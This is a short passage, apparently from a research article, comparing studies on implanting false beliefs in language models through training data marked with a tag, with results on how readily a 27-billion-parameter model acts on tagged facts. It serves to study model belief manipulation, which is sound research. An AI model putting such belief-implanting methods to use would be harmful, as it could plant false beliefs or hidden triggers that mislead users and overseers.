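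Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models accepted implanted claims at least as readily as smaller ones, but the experiments with the tag suggest the opposite. The 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90 per cent of tagged facts, but it had mostly learned to follow the tag. Before any reinforcement learning, the rate at which it acted on them without mentioning the prompt was at most 20 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models will be better at noticing when a tagged fact conflicts with what they know, which could make a false belief harder to implant.
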